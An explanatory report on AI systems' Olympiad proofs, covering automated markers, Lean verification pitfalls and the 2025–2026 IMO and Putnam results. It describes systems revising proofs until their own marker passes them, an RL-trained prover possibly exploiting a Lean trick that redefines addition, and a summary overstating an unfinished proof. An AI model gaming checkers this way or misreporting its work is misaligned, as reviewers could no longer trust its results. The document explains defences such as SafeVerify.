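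*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presented IMO-Bench, the largest public attempt to build a better benchmark. It came from the DeepMind team behind the 2025 gold-level score. Its proof test, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Of the advanced problems, 18 are new, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six come from the 2025 USAMO. Experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7, following guidelines that gave 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for none.

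| System | 18 new problems | 6 USAMO 2025 problems | All 30 advanced problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 61.1% | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure | 17.5% | 52.4% | 24.8% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 11.1% | 76.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 33.3% | 17.6% |

These figures suggest that Huang and Yang had not closed most of the gap between public models and DeepMind's private one. Their procedure added only 7 percentage points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Grok 4 Heavy's steep drop on new problems may mean that it had been trained on the USAMO problems, though the new problems may also have been harder.

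DeepMind's own score calls for some caution, because the company used the benchmark to guide its work towards the 2025 IMO and tested 170 internal systems on the advanced problems. Choosing systems by their results on one test tends to favour those that suit that test. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) reported in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that a newer version of Deep Think had reached about 90% by February 2026, and that Aletheia, a research system built on it, scored slightly higher with less computation. Human experts marked both systems' answers. The benchmark had been public for three months by then, and Luong and colleagues had warned that future models might train on it.

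They also released ProofAutoGrader for people who could not afford experts. It has Gemini 2.5 Pro mark a proof using the problem, a reference solution and the marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across the 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

A high correlation means that the marker ranks models in roughly the right order, but its marks can still be wrong. A marker that scored every model 20 percentage points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. Averages over 30 problems also hide errors on individual proofs. Such errors were common in a separate test, IMO-GradingBench, in which models sorted 1,000 expert-marked solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, without a reference solution. The best model, o3, was right 54%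 of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Automated markers do better when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. In the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of over 5,000 machine-written proofs that people have marked, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.4% correctly, compared with 90.4% for a human judge, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025).

### What model markers get wrong

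ProofAutoGrader sometimes misses an error in the overall logic of a proof or marks a correct but unconventional proof too harshly. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human marking, and relied on expert marking for their own main results.

Presentation can influence a marker too. In *Proof or Bluff?*, o3-mini gave its highest marks to QwQ, perhaps because QwQ's attempts were simple, and low marks to two models that wrote confusingly. Another marker, o4-mini, came much closer to the human judges' marks but favoured OpenAI's models. On average, it gave those four models 8.5 points more than the judges did, and the other seven 2.8 points more. Petrov and colleagues treated this as bias towards the company's own models. They also found that OpenAI's models wrote more clearly than most, so o4-mini may have been rewarding clear writing.

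The most serious errors arise when a system revises a proof until it passes the system's own marker. Dang and colleagues call the result a "cognitive well". Each round removes faults that the marker can detect, and the system may end up with a wrong proof whose remaining faults go undetected. Citing Luong and colleagues, they report that Huang and Yang's procedure produced solutions with five perfect internal marks on 28 of the 30 advanced problems. Most of these solutions were completely wrong. Huang and Yang had written, based on experience rather than measurement, that their verifier seldom missed critical errors.

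Dang and colleagues ran the procedure again and found that it had accepted only one wrong solution. The true rate is therefore uncertain, though they counted with ProofAutoGrader, which can also miss errors. The experts' overall score of 24.8% fits the higher figure better.

In the one case they found, the problem was to find all functions with a certain property. The solution proved two partial results and included an explicit note that it was incomplete and that the solver could not rule out the remaining functions. It still passed five checks in a row. Dang and colleagues traced such failures to a loophole in the verifier's instructions. The solver is supposed to present partial results honestly, and the verifier looks for faulty steps, so a partial proof without faulty steps can pass even though it doesn't solve the problem.

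### How false acceptances inflate a score

Dang and colleagues measured ProofAutoGrader on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, counting a mark of 6 or 7 as an acceptance. It accepted 31.7% of the solutions to which experts had given 5 or less, and rejected 6.2% of those to which they had given 6 or 7. Suppose that a system really solves a proportion *p* of the problems, and its developer reports the proportion that this marker accepts. The reported score will be about

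0.938*p* + 0.317(1 − *p*) = 0.317 + 0.621*p*.

| Problems really solved | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 88% |

A system that solves nothing gets almost a third of the marks. Two systems that solve 30% and 60% of the problems get reported scores 19 points apart instead of 30. The reported score increases linearly with the true score, so the ranking is still correct and the two scores correlate perfectly. If a system solves more than about 84% of the problems, the marker underestimates it, because the good proofs it rejects outnumber the bad proofs it accepts.

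The error rates will differ for other systems and problems, so nobody can correct a published score with this formula alone. A developer could have experts mark a random sample of the accepted and rejected proofs, and publish the error rates for that system.

Repeated attempts make false acceptances more likely. Dang and colleagues built a stricter marker that accepted 17.2% of bad solutions. If a system wrote ten wrong proofs and the marker's errors were independent, the marker would accept at least one of them 85% of the time. Requiring each proof to pass three independent checks would cut this to 5%. But three checks by the same model aren't independent, because a model that misses a gap once is likely to miss it again. Passing five checks, or even DeepSeek's 64, is therefore weaker evidence than passing the same number of independent checks.

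Training against a marker creates a similar problem, since the system learns to write whatever that marker accepts. Shao and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, using their own verifier as the judge. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest in every category, but only it had been trained to satisfy a verifier of the same kind. The marks that experts gave its contest proofs are much better evidence.

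### Markers that help a system and markers that measure it

The stricter marker sorted only 28% of the IMO-GradingBench solutions into the right category, yet it worked better inside Dang and colleagues' system than a version that sorted 50% correctly. When the marker rejects a good proof, the system makes another attempt, but when it accepts a bad one, the search ends. A marker for reporting scores has to avoid both errors, so one that works well inside a system may be unsuitable for reporting.

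To escape cognitive wells, Dang and colleagues' system takes the doubtful claims out of a proof and gives each to fresh copies of the model that have not seen the surrounding argument. One copy tries to prove the claim and another tries to disprove it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the advanced problems. Without this step, it scored 34%, even with a large computing budget. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6% at about $9 per problem. That is close to DeepMind's 90%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because ProofAutoGrader marked Dang and colleagues' solutions, while people marked DeepMind's.

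Some later systems use a model to check the prose but rely on Lean for the final check. Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath*, use Huang and Yang's loop to write an informal solution, accept it after three successful checks, and then translate it into a formal proof. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, use a separate reviewer that sees the finished attempt but not the reasoning that led to it, and also require a Lean proof of a trusted formal statement. In both systems, a missed error in the prose can waste hours of computation, but the final proof must still pass Lean's check.

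## 2025 to 2026: what a checked Lean proof establishes

Developers often describe a solution as "verified in Lean", but the phrase can mean several things. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the kernel accepts a proof from whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. A careful reader of an Olympiad solution has up to five things to check.

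| Question | Who or what checks it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file compile? | Lean | An error message, or a warning about `sorry` |
| Is the proof complete, with no extra axioms? | Lean's `#print axioms` command | `sorryAx` or another extra name in the list |
| Is the theorem the same as the one in a reference file? | A comparison program | A report of a mismatch |
| Does the reference statement mean what the problem says? | A person who knows Lean, perhaps with help from a model | Often not until someone reads the statement closely |
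| If there is also a prose proof, do the two agree? | A person who reads both | Only in the reading |

### A file that compiles without proving its theorem

In Problem 6 of IMO 2009, a grasshopper starts at 0 and makes *n* jumps to the right. The jump lengths are different positive integers, and the grasshopper can use them in any order. There are *n* − 1 forbidden points, and the final landing point is not one of them. Contestants had to prove that some order avoids every forbidden point. They averaged 0.168 points out of 7.

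In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) gave this problem to Harmonic's system, Aristotle. After about eight hours, it returned a file that compiles. The file contains complete proofs of four lemmas, but the main theorem is only stated, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

The lemmas cover the easier part of a possible proof. That proof starts with the order of jumps that makes the sum of the safe landing points as large as possible. If the grasshopper jumps from *P* to a forbidden point *P* + *x*, and its next jump has length *y*, swapping the two jumps replaces *P* + *x* with *P* + *y* and leaves every other landing point unchanged. If *P* + *y* were safe, the swap would increase the sum, so *P* + *y* must be forbidden too. Aristotle did not prove the remaining part, which is that such swaps produce at least *n* different forbidden points. This would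 be a contradiction, because there are only *n* − 1.

Anyone who opens the file can see the `sorry`, but one in a lemma from another file is easier to miss. According to the Lean manual, the editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if that proof relies on an unproved lemma.

### The three standard axioms

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those that enter through its lemmas. A normal Mathlib proof uses at most three:

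- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat equivalent objects as equal, such as integers with the same remainder after division by 7.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty.

If a theorem depends on an unfinished proof, its list of axioms includes `sorryAx`. The list for the grasshopper theorem would include it, but the lists for the four lemmas would not.

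A calculation that Lean runs as an ordinary program also adds an axiom. Harmonic's 2025 solutions to problems 3 and 4 contained such calculations, all of them harmless. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a harmful one. The company had found a Lean text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different results. That contradiction let it "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue ticks beside the proof. The kernel was not at fault, because it had only accepted the compiled program's result as an axiom, which `#print axioms` listed. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days of the report.

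### Comparing the theorem with a reference

A file can pass both of these checks and still prove the wrong theorem. In May 2025, after a DeepSeek prover had found a bug, Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked whether anything confirmed that the theorem Lean had stored was the expected one. Five days later, Rute (2025) gave an example like this:

```lean
local instance fakeAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

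theorem oops : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication, so the theorem actually states that 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles, Lean lists no suspect axioms, and the theorem is displayed as 1 + 0 = 0. The file also passes lean4checker, a program that runs stored proofs through the kernel again. Rute's concern was that an AI trained by reinforcement learning could discover a trick like this and use it repeatedly. The concern is reasonable, since training that rewards every accepted proof would reward these too.

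The remedy is to compare the submission with a statement that the prover did not write. *SafeVerify*, a program by a developer known as GasStationManager, does this with two compiled files. The reference file contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in the gaps, and the submission must fill them. The program works in four steps:

1. It runs the contents of both files through the kernel again.
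2. It looks in the submission for every definition and theorem in the reference file, with the same name and type.
3. It checks that the submission has not changed any definition that was already complete.
4. It rejects any axiom beyond the standard three.

A failure produces a message such as "theorem type mismatch" or "uses disallowed axioms". Rute's example would fail the second step, because its plus sign refers to a different operation. Harmonic's two proofs that use compiled calculations would fail the fourth. ByteDance's proofs from IMO 2025 use an older version of Lean, and SafeVerify has a special version for checking them.

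This method cannot fully check problems that ask the solver to determine an answer. The reference file leaves the answer as `sorry`, so SafeVerify would accept an answer that only restates the question, and a person still has to check the answer.

SafeVerify also does not recheck imported libraries, and it cannot stop malicious code from tampering with the computer while the file compiles. Lean's developers now offer a stricter tool, comparator, which builds the submission in an isolated environment, compares the theorem with the reference, and can check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The Lean manual recommends comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones.

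### Errors in a standard benchmark

None of these tools helps if the reference statement is wrong. The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 problems from competitions and textbooks, each in prose and in Lean, and developers of Lean provers have relied on it for years. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed every problem and found that the two versions did not match for more than half of them. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove.

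Many errors made a problem easier. One problem is to find *x* if √(*x* + √(*x* + √(*x* + …))) = 9. The expression under the outermost root is *x* + 9, so *x* = 72. The Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(*x* + 9) and didn't include the answer, 72. The Lean version of another problem, from a 1990 American contest, had three extra assumptions, which ruled out division by zero.

A Lean statement can look correct and still be unprovable. One problem is to prove that if ∛*r* + 1/∛*r* = 3, then *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. The Lean version wrote the cube root as *r* to the power 1/3. When *r* is negative, Mathlib's power function returns half the cube root of |*r*|, so (−8)<sup>1/3</sup> is 1 instead of the usual −2. Let *t* = (3 + √5)/2, so that *t* + 1/*t* = 3, and let *r* = −8*t*³. Mathlib's "cube root" of this *r* is *t*, so the assumption holds. But *r* is negative, so *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is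 also negative and cannot be 5778. Ospanov and colleagues confirmed in Lean that a negative counterexample exists, then repaired the statement by defining the usual cube root.

They published two corrected versions of the benchmark. One still includes the answers in the problem statements. The other follows the original competitions more closely, so a prover may have to find the answer or choose from several options. The table gives the percentage of problems in the test half that each prover solved in 32 attempts.

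| Prover | Original | Corrected | Competition version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (7B) | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |

The corrections lowered every score by 5 to 10 percentage points but left the ranking unchanged. On the 45 test problems with the most drastic simplifications, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 10 after the corrections, down from 21. Goedel-Prover-V2, however, solved 9 of the 16 problems that had been unprovable before.

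The errors mattered more when the system had to translate the problems itself. Ospanov and colleagues gave the original prose problems to a system that combined a translator from the Kimina project with Goedel-Prover-V2. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when experts withheld credit for drastically simplified problems. On the corrected benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Much of the original gap therefore came from faults in the benchmark.

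Models were unreliable judges of translations. An automated judge rated 97.5% of the test translations by Herald, another translator, as correct, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%. Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, which gave the judge many chances to approve a wrong translation. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was often stricter than the experts.

Google DeepMind maintains another corrected copy, also called *MiniF2F*, from which it has removed all known false statements. A score on *miniF2F* is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the version.

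### Reviewing statements in larger projects

An Olympiad statement usually fits on one screen, but in a larger project a statement's meaning can depend on definitions in many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, along with the definitions needed to understand them. Of these, 110 did not match their mathematical source. The team searched the projects' histories for suspected mistakes, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common errors are. The most common fault, in 48 statements, was a wrong condition on when the theorem applies.

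One theorem concerned a sequence of random quantities, each with an average of zero given everything known beforehand. The Lean version accidentally required each quantity to be known one step too early. A quantity that is already known and has an average of zero must be zero, so the proof was valid but almost useless, because the theorem covered only sequences of zeros.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol classified 82.7% of the statements correctly, the best result among six models. With a simple prompt it detected 81% of the mismatches. A more structured prompt raised this to 93% but produced more false alarms and lowered overall accuracy to 74.6%. The structured prompt is better for a first screening, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never look at an error the model missed. The scores warrant some caution because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels, and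 a human annotator decided only the cases Astra was unsure about.

Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, suggest giving each theorem two grades from 0 to 4. The technical grade describes the state of the proof:

- **0:** only prose exists.
- **1:** a Lean statement compiles, but its proof is `sorry` or relies on an added axiom.
- **2:** the theorem's own proof is finished, but it depends on unfinished lemmas or a compiled calculation.
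- **3:** everything is proved from the standard axioms.
- **4:** the result also meets Mathlib's standards and its maintainers have reviewed it.

The credited grade also depends on the statement. It cannot exceed the technical grade, and it is at most 2 if the theorem covers only a special case, or 0 if an added assumption weakens the claim. On this scale, the grasshopper theorem has a technical grade of 1 and its four lemmas have 3. Harmonic's proofs with compiled calculations would get 2. An Olympiad solution needs a 3 for both grades, and adding it to Mathlib would bring no benefit.

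Mickus and Petkevičius tested the scale on ten projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying integers. The campaign's website listed five as proved, but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, a DeepSeek model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none made progress on the open target. The meaning of one expression had changed because Lean computed 1/7 in whole numbers as 0, and so evaluated 12<sup>1/7</sup> as 1. One person graded all the statements, so the scale has yet to be tested for agreement between reviewers.

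Reviewers faced the same questions with AI proofs of research results in autumn 2026. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard himself compiled Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mickus and Petkevičius describe how reviewers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has about 17.4 million lines. The reviewers compared the theorem with the definition already in Mathlib and ran independent kernels over the whole proof, so they did not have to read every lemma. That approach works less well for a new result with no established Lean statement. Qiu and colleagues cite an OpenAI manuscript about two-dimensional complexes. Its Lean theorem omits the condition on dimension, as OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation.

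### When prose accompanies the Lean proof

Developers often publish an explanation alongside a Lean file, and Lean does not check whether the two agree. This matters most for Olympiad problems, because everyone already knows that the theorem is true and the marks are for the argument. A faulty prose proof gains no marks from a valid Lean proof of the same theorem. For example, Aristotle's draft for problem 4 of 2025 contained a false claim about decreasing sequences that was corrected in the Lean version. If Harmonic had published both, the Lean file would have passed every check despite the error in the draft.

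A summary can also make an unfinished proof sound more complete than it is. Aristotle's summary of the grasshopper attempt described the final count as the remaining step, but Lau found that the Lean file contains neither a lemma for that step nor a proof that the theorem would follow from it.

### A well-documented release: AxiomProver

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, with two three-hour papers of six problems each. On 6 December 2025, the company Axiom Math ran its system AxiomProver on that year's problems, which it received from an official proctor after each paper began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12 problems in Lean, 8 of them before the exam ended. The details below come from Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

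| Problem | Solved by the end of the exam | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | 110 | 7 million | 652 |
| A2 | Yes | 185 | 6 million | 556 |
| A3 | Yes | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 |
| A4 | Yes | 107 | 8 million | 960 |
| A5 | No | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| A6 | No | 259 | 16 million | 588 |
| B1 | Yes | 270 | 7 million | 1,386 |
| B2 | Yes | 65 | 2 million | 417 |
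| B3 | Yes | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 |
| B4 | No | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 |
| B5 | Yes | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 |
| B6 | No | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 |

The release clearly marks the four late solutions, and one command, `lake run verify`, runs SafeVerify on all twelve. SafeVerify's developer helped lead the AxiomProver team, but this matters little because anyone can inspect the program and run it. Readers still have to compare the reference statements with the exam paper.

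The times are harder to interpret because Axiom Math did not define them. It lists B1 and B5 as solved during the 180-minute paper, but gives their times as 270 and 354 minutes. These may be totals for work that ran in parallel, or they may come from a later run. The company also did not report how many attempts the system made or who wrote the Lean statements, though it promised a technical report. Its files allow others to rebuild the proofs but not to rerun the process that produced them, a distinction made by Jiang and colleagues.

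Axiom's commentary compares AxiomProver's proofs of the Putnam 2025 problems with those of the company's mathematicians. For A5, both used the same idea, which takes a few paragraphs in prose and 2,054 lines in Lean. For B1, a geometry problem, the mathematicians had to draw a diagram before they could follow the system's proof. In a discussion opened by Zhao (2026), *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Joseph Myers welcomed such comparisons but wanted many independent attempts from several systems, so that researchers could count how often each approach appeared and how long it took.

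### The gap between prose and Lean

In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for a language model to prove something in Lean than in prose. Lean experts translated all 60 problems from IMO-ProofBench, DeepMind's test of written proofs, to make Lean-IMO-Bench.

In prose, Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 55.2% of the marks on the 30 basic problems and 17.6% on the 30 advanced ones. In Lean, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 20.0% and 3.3%, even with 128 attempts at each problem. On average, 4.6% and 0.2% of its attempts succeeded. These figures don't measure the gap between prose and Lean exactly, because they come from different models and only the prose solutions could earn partial marks. In a more informative test, Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof to translate. It still solved only 20.0% and 3.3% of the problems, so writing valid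 Lean was a major obstacle in itself.

LEAP tries to remove this obstacle without training a specialised prover. It first has Gemini 3.1 Pro write a proof and correct it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas and proves the theorem from them, with `sorry` allowed only in the new lemmas. Lean checks this plan, and a model reviews whether the lemmas are easier than the original goal. LEAP then works on each lemma in the same way and stores the results so other plans can reuse them. Without this reuse, its score on the advanced problems fell from 56.7% to 40.0%.

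The review of the lemmas matters because Lean will accept a plan that makes no progress. When Kung and colleagues removed the review, LEAP failed to solve Putnam problem A5 in all eight attempts. In one case it proposed a lemma identical to its starting goal.

| System | Attempts per problem | Basic problems solved | Advanced problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 128 | 10.0% | 0% |
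| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | 2 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Aristotle | 2 | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

In this table, an "attempt" is a single piece of generated text for the first two systems and a long search for the others. Hilbert's search could last up to seven days.

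LEAP also solved all 12 Putnam problems, in a reported total of 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. The comparison with AxiomProver is weak because nobody outside Axiom Math knows what the AxiomProver figure measures.

A good procedure around the model narrows the gap between prose and Lean, but the gap is still substantial. Dang and colleagues' system, which also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.6% on the same advanced problems in prose, though the marking was automated. Geometry accounts for much of the difference. LEAP solved only one of the eight advanced geometry problems, but 16 of the other 22, including every problem in algebra and number theory. The six others it failed were all in combinatorics.

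## July 2026: perfect scores under several kinds of marking

The 2026 Olympiad gave both kinds of system a new set of problems. Contestants sat the papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and seven of the 666 scored full marks. The IMO reported that three of the seven were Chinese, and the MAA reported that two were on the US team. The Chinese team came first with 232 of 252 points.

By 24 July, three companies and one investor had reported perfect scores of 42 out of 42 for at least six AI systems. These scores came from very different kinds of marking.

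### The six problems

Cline, the software company that put the cost of a gold-level score at 12 cents, ran eight models on the problems and published the contestants' median marks beside its results.

| Problem | Task | Contestants' median | Models with 7, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove that a process on 2,026 numbers always ends with the same single number above 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Prove that a circle's centre is equally far from the midpoints of two sides of a triangle | 1 | 2 |
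| 3 | Find how much of a stick the first player can be sure of getting | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Find which angles a player can force by cutting up a triangle | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Find all functions that satisfy a double inequality | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | Prove that a sequence defined by common factors follows a repeating pattern | 0 | 2 |

Problems 2, 3 and 6 were hard for both people and models. Only problem 5 was hard for people but easy for nearly every model.

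In problem 4, Shan-Yu chooses a paper triangle. On each turn, Mulan cuts it from one corner to a point on the opposite side, and Shan-Yu throws away one of the two pieces. Mulan wins when the remaining triangle has an angle of exactly *θ*. She can force a win if and only if 180° is a multiple of *θ*.

The two angles at *P* add up to 180°, so in that case, if one of them is a multiple of *θ*, the other is too. Mulan can find such a cut unless the triangle already has an angle that is a multiple of *θ*. Whichever piece Shan-Yu keeps then has an angle *qθ* for some whole number *q*. If *q* is more than 1, Mulan cuts this angle into *θ* and (*q* − 1)*θ*. Shan-Yu has to keep the piece with the angle (*q* − 1)*θ*, and Mulan repeats the cut until the angle is *θ*. For *θ* = 45° and an equilateral triangle, the first cut makes two right angles at *P*, and the second cuts the remaining right angle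 in half.

If 180° is not a multiple of *θ*, Shan-Yu can start with an equilateral triangle, whose angles are not multiples of *θ*. Checking the cases shows that no cut can then give both pieces an angle that is a multiple of *θ*, so Shan-Yu can always keep a piece without one.

Problem 3 is much harder. Liu Bang marks up to *n* points on a stick of length 1, and Xiang Yu marks up to *n* more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns picking pieces, with Liu Bang going first. Each player does best by taking the largest piece left, so Xiang Yu wants the pieces to come in equal pairs.

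Liu Bang's best marks divide the stick into lengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The totals of any two separate groups of these lengths differ by at least the shortest length, *δ* = 1/(2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1). Xiang Yu can keep the difference between their shares to at most *δ*, however Liu Bang marks the stick. The *n* + 1 lengths have 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> possible group totals between 0 and 1, so two of these totals differ by at most *δ*. Xiang Yu cuts the two groups so that they match piece for piece, apart from a remainder of at most *δ*, and halves every other length. With the best marks, Liu Bang gets half the stick plus half of *δ*, which is 2<sup>*n*</sup>/(2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1), or two-thirds of the stick when *n* = 1.

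A full solution must also show that Xiang Yu never needs more than *n* marks, and that no other way of marking does better against Liu Bang's lengths. A grader could easily find a gap in either step.

### Two scores from the official process

AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported on 23 July that two Chinese companies had announced full marks. Huawei had tested a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, had tested a language model called dots-note-3.0. Technology companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers received the solutions for marking.

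This was more orderly than the improvised marking of 2025, but the terms come from the companies. AFP does not quote the IMO or say how long the time limit was, whether the systems could use tools, how many attempts they made or who read the solutions. The evidence is weaker for Celia, because the description of the marking comes from Xiaohongshu. AFP quotes Huawei only on Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities".

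AFP also does not say how many companies entered. It called these two the first to announce scores and said others might follow, so readers cannot tell whether every company that entered got full marks or some did badly and did not report it.

*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, *South China Morning Post*, 2026) added that dots-note-3.0 was still a beta version and the lightest of three models in its family. Xiaohongshu said it would release the model as open source "in the near future". Outsiders could then test it on new problems, which matters more than rechecking its solutions to these six.

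### Four scores from a LinkedIn post

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four AI models and wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. According to AFP, the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model is Kimi K3. AFP does not say who or what marked the solutions.

Cline also tested Kimi K3 and gave it only 35, even though it counted the model's best mark on each problem. The model got 4 points on problem 2 and 3 on problem 6. Das may have used better settings or had a luckier run, or Das's marker may have been more generous. Without the proofs and the marks, we can't tell why the two scores differ.

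The Axiom Math score should be the easiest to check because the company's AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean. A complete set of files, like the one Axiom Math published after the 2025 Putnam contest, would settle most questions about marking. AFP reported only the IMO total, not who wrote the Lean statements, how the system found the answers or how long it took.

Three of the 2026 problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. In problem 5 the answer is a set of functions, *f*(*x*) = *x* + *c* for every constant *c* ≥ 0. A person would have to check that the submitted answer does not just restate the question. Problem 2 is a geometry problem, and earlier Lean systems handed geometry to a separate program. In its commentary on the Putnam, Axiom Math (2026) argued that a geometry engine is "not a must-have". If AxiomProver solved problem 2 in Lean, its score is the first known total of 42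 that does not require trusting a geometry engine, which makes the missing details more important.

### Twenty-four proofs by Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives much more detail. Opus 5 was told to write a rigorous, self-contained proof for each problem. It had no tools and could produce at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. Its knowledge ended in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it is very unlikely to have seen the problems in training.

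Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem, then checked the scheme against public solutions. These appeared almost at once, with Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) dated 17 July, the day after the second paper. Three models then marked each proof independently: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it.

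Opus 5 wrote four proofs of each problem, and the panel accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one proof per problem and gave each proof 7 points. Anthropic had decided beforehand to use the first proof in the packet, so nobody could choose the best of the four.

This design avoids most of the selection that made the 2025 scores hard to interpret, because every attempt counted except those that ran out of tokens. Anthropic repeated those with the model set to think less, and one of the 24 proofs came from such a repeat. A contestant who runs out of time does not get another try, but the rule did not depend on whether the proof was right, and Anthropic disclosed it.

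Twenty-four successes are also better evidence of reliability than six. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model with a success rate below 88% would get all 24 right less than 5% of the time. For six successes out of six, the same calculation gives a threshold of only about 61%. Opus 5's success rate is less certain than the 88% threshold implies, because four attempts at the same problem are not independent.

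The panel could also have missed an error. Suppose it passed 17% of wrong proofs, the rate that Dang and colleagues measured for their stricter marker. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of it passing three wrong proofs would be only 0.5%. The panel's marks are therefore good evidence that nearly all the proofs were right, but weaker evidence that every one was. The human marks provide some of the missing evidence, because they cover all six problems and an error that Opus 5 made every time would have appeared in the first proof too.

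Anthropic does not name the experts or say how many there were. It says they marked "according to the IMO rubric", although the IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential. This hardly matters for complete proofs. A bigger weakness is that the system card includes none of the 24 proofs, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind published theirs in 2025.

### How a 12-cent run reached gold

Cline tested its eight models inside its own software, so it had an interest in showing that cheap models work well there, but the test had several safeguards. The models' only tool was one for submitting a solution, and Cline checked the records of each run for web browsing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Cline published the solutions and the records.

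| Model | Marks on problems 1–6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
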